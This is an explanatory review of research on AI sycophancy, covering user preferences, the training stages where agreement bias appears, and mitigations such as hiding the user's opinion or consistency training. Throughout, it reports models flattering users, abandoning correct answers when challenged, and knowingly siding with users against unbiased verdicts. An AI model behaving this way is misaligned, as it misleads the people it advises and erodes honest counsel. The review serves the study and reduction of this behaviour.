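Studies disagree about what people prefer mostly because they asked people to compare different things. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested several levels of sycophancy in one experiment. Two hundred people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was given no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. The table compares the results with those of the other studies.

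| Study | Less agreeable chatbot | More agreeable chatbot | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Condemns the user's actions | Justifies the user's actions | The more agreeable one |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Neutral or challenging | Affirms the user's views | The more agreeable one, by a majority |
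| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary model | The ordinary model |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Ordinary model | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary model | More sycophantic | The ordinary model, very slightly |

Users' approval seems to rise as a chatbot becomes less critical, then level off once it is about as agreeable as current models. The ordinary model in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests. On five-point scales, its users rated it 0.78 points higher for respect and 0.52 points higher for trust than other users rated the version that put accuracy first. Ratings like these would discourage developers from making a chatbot much less agreeable, but wouldn't reward them for making it more agreeable.

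Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of the market fits this pattern. They sent their standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All the models gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. The GPT-4o update fits less well, because the users who tried it before release seemed to like a model more sycophantic than the one it replaced. However, they may have liked it for other changes in the update.

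Users' apparent preference for agreement may partly be a preference for politeness. The version of the chatbot that put accuracy first had instructions to be respectful, but its tone still differed from the others'. The researchers say they can't tell whether users disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it. If users disliked the tone, developers could make corrections more popular without making them less accurate.

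The findings about harm may conflict because the studies involved different kinds of problems. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend has a self-image to protect, which isn't usually true of someone estimating a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage when a person's identity or ego is involved. They included moral problems and found no significant difference between those and the others, but deciding how much to send a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a friend.

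The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt and what they intended to do, while most of Conlon and Schwardmann's problems involved choices with real money at stake. What people say they intend to do after a flattering conversation may change before they next see the friend.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues, in their live conversations, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a harsh one. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people less willing to apologise, the harsh one may have made them more willing, or both. An experiment on personal conflicts that included a group with no chatbot would help to separate these effects.

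### Whether people discount agreement

In the economic models, a boss who knows that an adviser slants reports gives those reports less weight. An adviser who would predict success whatever the evidence gains no credibility by predicting it. If users and raters discounted agreement in the same way, a chatbot would gain little trust by agreeing with them.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what happens if people don't discount a chatbot's replies at all. In their model, a user tells a chatbot their guess about how the world works. The chatbot replies with an example chosen to fit the guess, and the user treats the example as independent evidence.

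Suppose a user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to find the rule that produced them. The user guesses "even numbers going up by two", but the real rule is "any three even numbers". The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If the numbers can go up to 100, only 48 sequences fit the user's guess, while 125,000 fit the real rule. If the user thinks the chatbot picked a sequence at random from those the rule allows, they will consider this one about 2,600 times as likely under their guess as under the real rule, and will become almost certain that their guess is right.

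If a user knows that the chatbot always picks examples to match the guess, seeing 8, 10, 12 should not change the user's odds. This follows from Bayes' theorem, because the chatbot would have been just as likely to offer those numbers under either rule.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such examples don't bring users as a group any closer to the truth. If each rule is guessed as often as the first evidence makes it probable, then

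average of P(rule | first evidence, chatbot's example) = P(rule | first evidence),

where the average is over users' guesses and the examples they receive. Individual users grow more confident in whatever they guessed, but the true rule gains no ground overall.

They tested the prediction on 557 people with this puzzle. Participants saw three sequences, the first of which was 2, 4, 6. After each one, they stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The table shows results for four of the five ways the chatbot chose the later sequences.

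| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fit the real rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot thus had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm the participant's guess. A fifth version was instructed to praise participants' thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Flattering language was apparently less of a problem than the choice of evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

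Even a completely sceptical user can't find the real rule if every example also fits the wrong one, so the low discovery rate doesn't show that people were gullible. The rise in confidence is better evidence of gullibility, because a user who fully discounted the examples should have become no more confident. But the rise was small, at 5.4 points, which could mean that people partly discounted the examples. Batista and Griffiths assume that users don't discount them and didn't measure whether they do. A study could test this by telling half of the participants how the chatbot picks its sequences and seeing whether their confidence still rises.

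Conlon and Schwardmann's data give little support to their suggestion that people may have learned to discount agreeable advice, much as employers discount a perfect transcript from a school where everyone gets top grades. The more sycophantic chatbot tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary one, yet it made participants more certain of their decisions. Participants who named sycophancy as a major concern about AI responded to the ordinary chatbot much as everyone else did.

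People seem to discount flattery even less in personal conflicts. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as objective equally often, Stanford reports. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right, and usually expressed approval in neutral, academic-sounding language.

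Some users stop trusting a chatbot that approves of everything. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one who found ChatGPT's praise annoying and no longer trusted its evaluations. But only about 1.29% of the discussions it analysed reported a problem of this kind. Constant praise may also be easier to notice over weeks of use than in a single answer, which is often all that a rater sees.

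## Is preference training where sycophancy starts?

If models showed no sycophancy until they trained on raters' choices, raters' slight preference for agreement would explain it well. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested models on questions from imaginary users who first described themselves and their opinions. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those tests, large models fresh from pretraining already tended to side with the user, and RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency. In later tests, Google's larger pretrained models also sided with users, while OpenAI's did so barely or not at all.

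Outsiders can rarely observe commercial training. But some developers of open models release a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage, and several groups have used these checkpoints to look for the point where sycophancy appears.

### Scores at each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on three benchmarks. The first challenged the model with a wrong answer, sometimes backed by an invented citation, and counted how often the model gave up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine. The second used Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, on which a neutral model would side with the user 50% of the time. The third measured how often the model's personal advice validated the user, avoided clear guidance or accepted a doubtful assumption. The table gives six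 of the nine comparisons, in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Wrong answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
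| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's score was already at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of 0.3 points.

The largest late increase came after preference training. OLMo 3's score on the opinion questions rose by 11.7 points in its last training stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be checked. Yang and colleagues don't identify the cause.

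The 92% figure makes the early stages look slightly more important than they are, because it counts opinion scores from zero instead of from the neutral 50%. Most of the bias still came before preference training when measured from 50%. The fine-tuned Tülu 3 had 83% of the preference-trained model's bias, and the fine-tuned OLMo 3 had 68% of the final model's.

The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. When OLMo 3 advised people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, preference training raised the share of validating answers from 74% to 88%, but reduced the share that accepted the person's framing of the problem from 88% to 71%. Fine-tuning made Tülu 3 less likely to give up correct answers in mathematics (from 55% to 28%), but more likely to do so in medicine (from 61% to 80%).

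The scores for pretrained models are the least reliable, because these models often ramble or invent further questions. On the advice benchmark, the researchers could use only 15% to 48% of these models' answers.

### What the training data can and can't show

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They gave each model 450 opinion questions, once with the answer that sided with the user and once with the other answer, and recorded how its internal activity differed. They associate the average difference, a pattern of activity called a "direction", with sycophancy. Adding this direction while SmolLM3 answered 20 new requests raised its sycophancy from 23 to 50 on a 100-point scale. The same step raised OLMo 3's sycophancy only from 27 to 28.

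They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated the direction. Preference examples scored higher than fine-tuning examples for OLMo 3, lower for Tülu 3 and the same for SmolLM3. But the developers had used 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that models may get most of their exposure to sycophancy during fine-tuning.

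The high-scoring examples give reason for doubt. OLMo 3's top dataset consists of mathematics problems about invented people, such as a farmer named Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows to check a news report. Calculating the herd's average weight isn't sycophantic. The direction came from questions that open with a user's biography, so it may partly respond to named people or cheerful wording.

Comparing averages is also a poor way to judge preference data, because models learn from the difference between two answers in preference training. Yang and colleagues report that the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families, and they describe their scores as suggestive rather than causal. A direct test would be to retrain the models without the high-scoring datasets and check whether they become less sycophantic.

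### Why studies find different starting points

Part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than its original answer's lead. If a pretrained model's answer leads the user's by 1 in log-odds and the claim reduces that lead by 1.5, the model switches. If later training raises the lead to 5 and the claim's effect to 3, the model keeps its answer even though the claim now moves it twice as far. In the 13 checkpoints they tested, training after pretraining made the typical lead roughly 2 to 20 times as large.

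With this correction, they found two behaviours that start at different times. When a claim came before the question, every pretrained model moved towards it, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. A model that predicts human text could easily learn this, since writers often accept what an expert has just said. But some of the movement had nothing to do with deference, because merely mentioning that B was an option had at least half the effect of a professor saying the answer was B.

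Pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Fine-tuned models gave up correct answers more often than equally confident pretrained models. Preference training then made this less common in Tülu 3 and more common in OLMo 2.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also found a large change at fine-tuning. They tested seven misleading cues, including a user's suggested answer and worked examples with wrong answers. OLMo 2 switched from a correct answer to the suggested one 5.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 57.7% after. Four of the five pretrained models they tested rarely followed the cues, which is hard to reconcile with the early deference other studies report.

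The exception was Qwen2.5, which followed the cues more often before chatbot training than after. Its developers had used earlier chatbots to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, but they couldn't test it. If they are right, even a pretrained model may have learned habits from chatbots.

The widest survey, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), covers 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. Huang and Cai gave models a moral question with a verdict already filled in as the model's own, then had the user disagree. In OLMo 3, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The developers then added instruction-style text to the training data, and within 2,000 training steps the effect had grown to 59 points. In Apertus,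 the effect stayed low until fine-tuning. Across the models, it typically rose or fell by 11 points between the end of pretraining and the finished model.

Huang and Cai also found that later training affects which questions a model gives way on, even when the average hardly changes. In one case, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Two chatbots built from the same pretrained Llama model were given the same prefilled verdict. The user's disagreement raised the chance of a reversal from 12% to 94% in one and from 49% to 60% in the other. In models that went through fine-tuning, the checkpoint after preference training usually predicted most of the finished model's pattern of giving way, while the pretrained model predicted little of it. Preference training may therefore change which users get bad advice without changing the average score.

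### Preferences that pass on a habit

Preference training clearly increased sycophancy in one test of OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 factual questions in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model gave in to 12% of these challenges after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3 percentage points in the same model, but the fine-tuned model already gave in to 60% of their challenges, which named a wrong answer and often gave invented support for it.

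The preferences behind this increase didn't favour agreement. Another language model classified 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as endorsing the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for a missing detail.

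The habit came from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, the developers had used the large model Qwen3-32B for the preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected one. They wanted the chatbot to learn whatever made the large model better, but the large model also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one.

The mathematics shows how this can happen. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the choices is

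reward = ln(probability that C writes the answer / probability that R writes it).

Putting this reward into the formula for preference-based training gives

odds of giving in after training = odds before × (C's odds / R's odds)^β,

provided that what the chatbot learns from the pairs carries over to conversations with challenges. Suppose C gives in half the time and R 10% of the time, so that C's odds are nine times as high. With β = 0.5, training triples the chatbot's odds, and a model that gave in 12% of the time would do so 29% of the time. If the developers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate would fall to 4%.

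Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on answers from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs from the full dataset made little difference, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the data.

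Tülu 3's developers had GPT judge answers from many different models, and preference training slightly reduced sycophancy. But when Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with the Qwen pairs, sycophancy more than doubled.

Shapira and colleagues' theory can still describe the OLMo 3 result, because the learned reward favoured giving in. But the reward gap didn't come from a rater who liked agreement. The economic models have no obvious counterpart, because their advisers conform to an opinion the evaluator holds.

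### Do human preferences still contribute?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at human choices directly. They had a language model grade how agreeable the answers in three datasets were, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a dataset from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries.

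Many of these preferences were reasonable because the user's claim was valid. The datasets differed sharply on invalid claims. When those claims were about morals or relationships, preferences favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment leaned slightly towards disagreement. This fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

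In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same starting model. They trained a small Llama model using ratings from another language model, which had grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these instructions plainly rewarded agreement. The one for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate their views". After training, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions emphasised the value, 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite, and 37.9% when they were neutral.

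The reward therefore had a real effect, but it was small compared with the sycophancy that remained under neutral instructions. The researchers had also picked these values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. Values picked at random moved the rate in both directions.

Their last experiment involved no training. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

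Bhattacharjee and colleagues only partly agree with Yang and colleagues. Their findings weaken the idea that people generally teach models to flatter, but they didn't test pretrained or fine-tuned checkpoints, or train a model on the human choices they analysed.

Language models also supplied most of the preference data for all three families, so Yang and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about human preferences than their title suggests. None of the results shows what happens when a company trains on its own users' ratings, as OpenAI did before it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Commercial models are usually much larger than the ones tested, too, and Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in more. The results are better evidence that sycophancy can arise without user ratings than that those ratings are harmless.

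Preference training can amplify sycophancy that began earlier. Yang and colleagues found both increases and decreases, as one would expect if the reward favoured agreement in some cases and correction in others.

### What a change of reward can reach

In Prendergast's model, the worker conforms only because of how the firm pays him, so a fixed wage makes him honest. A fine-tuned chatbot is more like a new employee who learned the job by reading reports written by yes men. He may copy their habits even if nobody has paid him to agree.

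Tülu 3's opinion score gives a rough idea of how much changing the reward might reduce sycophancy. The final model sided with users 43.5 points more often than a neutral model would. About 22 of those points were present after pretraining, 13 came with fine-tuning, 7 with preference training and 1.5 with the last stage. If the developers had removed only the increase from preference training, about five-sixths of the bias would have remained. That share would differ for other models and benchmarks.

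A reward can also reduce the conformity a model starts with, but only if it favours correction over conformity. Rewarding both equally leaves the habit in place. With swapped preference labels, OLMo 3's rate of one kind of sycophancy fell from 12% to 0.6%, which shows that preference training can remove nearly all of it. But that version also learned to prefer the answers of a much weaker model, so developers would need a reward that reduces sycophancy without making the model worse in other ways.

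They can also change the training examples. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing data with sycophancy in mind from pretraining onwards, and Blank and colleagues suggest taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

Raters may still contribute to sycophancy in models that never trained on their choices. Other chatbots wrote much of the fine-tuning data for these open models, and those chatbots had been through preference training themselves, so they could have passed on their raters' preference for agreement. Yang and colleagues couldn't measure this influence because the companies that built the older chatbots haven't published how they trained them.

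## Does hiding the evaluator's opinion from the adviser help?

An adviser can't lean towards an opinion it doesn't know. In Prendergast's model, a manager who hides her estimate until the worker has reported gets an honest report. The firm could also let the worker hear the manager's opinion but have someone else judge his report, or judge him by results without looking at his advice. All three are forms of blinding, but they work for different reasons and suit language models to different degrees.

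### What hiding the opinion is worth

In the pricing example, the worker has his own research and a hint of the manager's estimate. Suppose the firm charges whatever price he reports. The mean squared error of that price is 0.83 if he uses both pieces of information honestly, 1.00 if the firm hides the hint, and 3.50 if he sees the hint and reports what pays best. Hiding the hint therefore loses a little information but prevents a much larger error.

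If the manager sets the price herself, hiding the hint does no harm, because it told the worker only what she already knew and she can add her own estimate to his report at the end. Her error is then 0.80, slightly lower than the 0.83 she gets when an honest worker has already mixed a noisy version of her opinion into his answer. Hiding the hint also restores most of his reason to do research.

But the firm has to hide the opinion well. The table shows what happens as the hint gets vaguer.

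| Noise variance of the hint | Error if the worker is honest | Error if he reports what pays best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| No hint | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A hint with a noise variance of 20 is a poor guide to the manager's opinion and contains almost no information about the best price. It still raises the error by 60%, because the worker is trying to predict her opinion and so gives the hint far more weight than is justified by what it reveals about the price.

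### Why real bosses reveal their views

Real bosses with yes men usually announce their views instead of hiding them. They also encourage employees to talk to one another, although *Why Yes Men* points out that a boss in Prendergast's model should prevent this if she judges employees against one another. The essay suggests that real bosses want to show dominance and to please superiors who value agreement. Such a boss would want to look open to dissent while quietly suppressing it, and the people who appointed him may prefer not to notice. The essay offers no data for either explanation, but a chatbot company could face a similar temptation if its customers like agreement.

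De Bettignies and Zabojnik study a manager with better motives. The worker has no reason to slant his report, so the manager worries only about how hard he works. Sharing her information makes his research easier, because he can avoid dead ends and doesn't have to rediscover what she knows, but it also makes his research matter less.

Suppose a project succeeds if the final price estimate is within $1 of the best price. If the worker's research is the only evidence, halving its noise variance from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of success from 68% to 84%. If the manager also has evidence with a noise variance of 0.5, the same improvement raises the chance only from 92% to 95%. A worker who knows about the manager's evidence therefore has less reason to put effort into improving the research.

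The manager therefore shares her information if it makes research much easier, hides it if it hardly helps, and sometimes shares and sometimes hides it if it helps moderately. Hiding it also teaches workers to suspect that a silent manager knows something, so they work less even when she knows nothing. If she could commit to a policy in advance, she would share more often in the moderate cases and at least as often in the others, and both she and the workers would benefit.

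A chatbot doesn't need this kind of encouragement to work, so the only reason to hide information from it is to keep it from slanting its advice toward the user's opinion. Sharing information is still useful, since a patient who lists the tests they have already had keeps the chatbot from suggesting them again. Ideally, the patient would share that evidence and hold back only the conclusion they have drawn from it.

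### Telling a model to ignore an opinion

People are poor at estimating what they would have thought without a piece of information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that language models have the same difficulty.

The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up. In each request, they gave the model both people's full accounts and asked it to choose a side. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side". Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of supporting a given account by 9.3 on average, enough to turn a 1% chance of support into 99%. The shift for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was 16.1.

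Instructions didn't fix this. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, it still showed a bias of 2.5 to 6.6 towards the user. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected, with a bias of 5.9 against the user. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 with every instruction they tried.

Telling a model to ignore an opinion leaves the opinion in the request, where it can still influence every word of the answer. To cancel its effect, the model would have to know how far the opinion had moved it. Christian and Mazor showed that models estimate this badly in a related test, which asked for decisions about people and mentioned their race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed by 3.9 in log-odds on average from the answers it gave when those details were left out. The difference grew to 9.2 when they asked what it would have decided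 without knowing race or gender. It was still 7.3 when they included a version of the request without those details and told the model to consider only that version.

An adviser can't favour the user's side if it doesn't know which side that is. For the disputes, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters and asked a fresh copy of the model for a verdict. They then showed that verdict to the model that knew which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, and Qwen showed a similar gap.

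Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they overruled a verdict that they could see was unbiased. The gap may not be enough to show this, because the label "my side" was still in the request and could have influenced the second answer in the same way as the first. Either way, a developer can avoid the problem by giving the user the blind verdict directly.

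The developer would have to do the redacting, though, because models that could consult a blind copy of themselves rarely did so for these disputes, and when they did, they often left out facts the copy needed. The disputes were also unusually easy to redact because both sides had given an account. A user who complains about a roommate normally gives only their own account, and hiding who wrote it would still leave the adviser without the roommate's side.

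### Turning statements into questions

Many requests contain a claim that a developer could turn into a neutral question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The researchers rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), with versions for and against, making 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them, and two language models scored the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

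Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Scores for the other forms were 24 percentage points higher, and rose as the user expressed more certainty. The researchers then tried several ways to reduce sycophancy in response to statements. The last column gives each method's estimated effect on a statistical scale where lower means less sycophantic.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Could the answering model see the original? | Estimated effect |
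|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | 1.13 |
| Instruction to answer without being sycophantic | Yes | 0.51 |
| The model turns it into a question, then answers | Yes | 0.16 |
| Another model turns it into a question and passes on only that | No | −0.55 |

The treatment that actually hid the statement worked best, which fits Christian and Mazor's results. The idea predates both studies. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), a model rewrote the user's text to keep only the relevant parts before answering, which made its answers more factual and less sycophantic.

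Part of the improvement that Dubois and colleagues found may be automatic. A neutral question contains no opinion for the answer to agree with, so a low sycophancy score doesn't show that the answer is better. The test questions had no correct answers, and the researchers say that more testing is needed to see whether rewriting questions keeps answers accurate. They also warn that rewriting could subtly change what a user meant, especially in medical or mental health conversations, and suggest exceptions for people who explicitly want reassurance.

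### Attributing the opinion to someone else

A less drastic option is to keep the opinion but present it as someone else's. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer that somebody believed. The models were 13.6% more sycophantic on average when the believer spoke in the first person ("I believe") than when the text described the same person in the third ("they believe"). *BASIL* also found that the user's beliefs influenced models much more than a third party's.

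Presenting the opinion as someone else's helps less than removing it. When Dubois and colleagues had models change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, sycophancy fell slightly, but by less than when they told the model not to be sycophantic. The new source may also sway the model more than the user would. In a study of in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues found that four recent models followed a false claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently reliable source. Crediting a user's guess to "an expert" could therefore make a model more likely to follow it.

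Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, put the model in the third person instead, telling it to reason as someone called Andrew. In debates where the user kept disagreeing, Google's Gemma 2 held its position for 3.9 turns on average as Andrew, compared with 2.4 when the researchers only encouraged it to think independently. But on questions that assumed something false, it did slightly worse as Andrew, at 1.7 turns compared with 2.0.

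Those questions show how hard it is to hide an opinion completely. "Why does Vorliera syndrome cause headaches?" implies that the disease exists, and a rewriter that only turns statements into questions would not change it. A question can also invite agreement, as "Right?" does in the title of *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which studies such endings across 106 models. *SWAY* (2026) measures how much models respond to the commitment that a user's wording conveys. Developers could use a similar measure to check how much of an opinion survives rewriting. The pricing example suggests that even faint traces of an opinion matter if training has rewarded agreement strongly enough.

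### Training a model to disregard opinions

Developers can also leave the opinion in the request and train the model to ignore it. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) generated training examples from 17 public datasets. Each example had a claim known to be true or false, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of whether it was true, and the researchers trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to give the correct answer. The user was often wrong, so a model could not reliably answer correctly by agreeing.

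After this training, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that had no correct answer. The researchers also tested absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, models that rejected these sums on their own tended to accept them when the user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them whatever the user thought, although the training examples contained no mathematics.

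The smallest model began to agree with every wrong sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it knew too little to tell true claims from false ones. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, an example whose correct answer contradicts the user looks like an instruction to disagree at random. They therefore removed claims that a model got wrong when it wasn't shown the user's opinion. When they skipped this step, one of the larger models behaved erratically.

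Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a method that doesn't need correct answers. They recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, added a user's preference for a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. This reduced sycophancy in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash without making them worse at the same kind of question when the user gave no opinion. Training the model's internal activity, rather than its answer, to match the neutral case reduced sycophancy about equally well. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the "student" in training gets the question with the user's opinion, while a "teacher" gets it without.

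Such training makes the blind answer the target, so when that answer is wrong, the model learns to stick to it. The tests rarely penalise this. In Irpan and colleagues' tests, the users always suggested wrong answers, so ignoring them was always right. Wei and colleagues' invented users were professors of linguistics giving their views on claims about linguistics. A real professor's opinion should be some evidence of whether such a claim is true, but the opinions in this data were no evidence at all.

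### When the adviser needs the user's view

Shapira and colleagues found signs that when models defer less to users, it is partly because they become less responsive to input in general. The researchers told models not to defer to the user, or directly adjusted the internal activity of open models. The models then adopted fewer of the user's suggestions, but also fewer from experts, textbooks and tools. The two declines correlated at about 0.9. When the researchers disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

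Blinding a single request avoids this side effect because it leaves the model unchanged. But it can also remove evidence that came with the opinion. A patient might write, "I think I have coeliac disease, because my sister has just been diagnosed with it." The guess is weak evidence, but the sister's diagnosis matters because the disease runs in families. A careless rewriter would delete both, and it takes some medical knowledge to see that the diagnosis should stay.

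Some requests can't be answered without the user's view. Nobody can judge an argument without reading its conclusion, or help someone choose a holiday without knowing what they like. For questions of fact, a chatbot could first answer a neutral version, then read the user's opinion and explain whether anything in it changes the answer. This resembles having the worker report before the manager speaks. The user would see both answers and could judge whether any change was justified. However, Christian and Mazor's results suggest that the second answer would still lean somewhat towards the user's opinion.

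### Letting someone else judge the advice

Hiding one manager's opinion from the worker may be unnecessary if a second manager judges him. Suppose the second manager's estimate is as noisy as the first's, but her errors are independent. The hint then helps the worker predict her opinion only as far as it helps him predict the truth. With a signal of $10 and a hint of $4, the report that pays him most is his honest estimate of $9, and the error is 0.83. This is better than hiding the hint, because he can still use the information in it.

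The result depends on the managers making different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the report that pays him most is $7 and the error rises to 1.5. If they make exactly the same errors, that report is $5 again and the error is 3.5. For the same reason, raters who share a popular misconception with the user would be poor protection.

Independent raters also help less if they like supportive answers. Developers could delete the user's opinion from the request before showing it to raters, who would then judge the answers as replies to a neutral question. But the answers would often reveal the opinion with phrases such as "you're right that".

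Once a model is trained, changing who will judge its answers seems to have little effect on them. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by similar amounts in both cases, although separate checks showed that the models could distinguish the two situations. This fits a habit of deferring to users better than an attempt to win their approval. However, the researchers told the models in both cases that their score depended only on accuracy, which may have weakened any incentive to please the user. The experiment also didn't test what would happen if developers used independent raters from the start of training.

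### Showing the evaluator only the result

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) considers hiding information from the evaluator rather than from the adviser. In his model, an agent wants to look able, and a boss can see how things turned out. Letting the boss also see what the agent did gives her more information, but it can make the agent ignore useful evidence.

Suppose a deal is equally likely to close or collapse, and an employee has to prepare for one or the other. The employee is equally likely to be able or weak, and doesn't know which he is. An able employee always recognises a deal that will close, but can only guess about one that will collapse. A weak employee can only guess about either. An employee who gets a signal that the deal will close is therefore more likely to be able, and one who gets a signal that it will collapse is more likely to be weak.

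If the boss sees what he did and expects him to follow his signal, she draws these conclusions:

| Employee prepares for | Deal | Probability that he is able |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | Closes | 67% |
| Closing | Collapses | 50% |
| Collapse | Closes | 0% |
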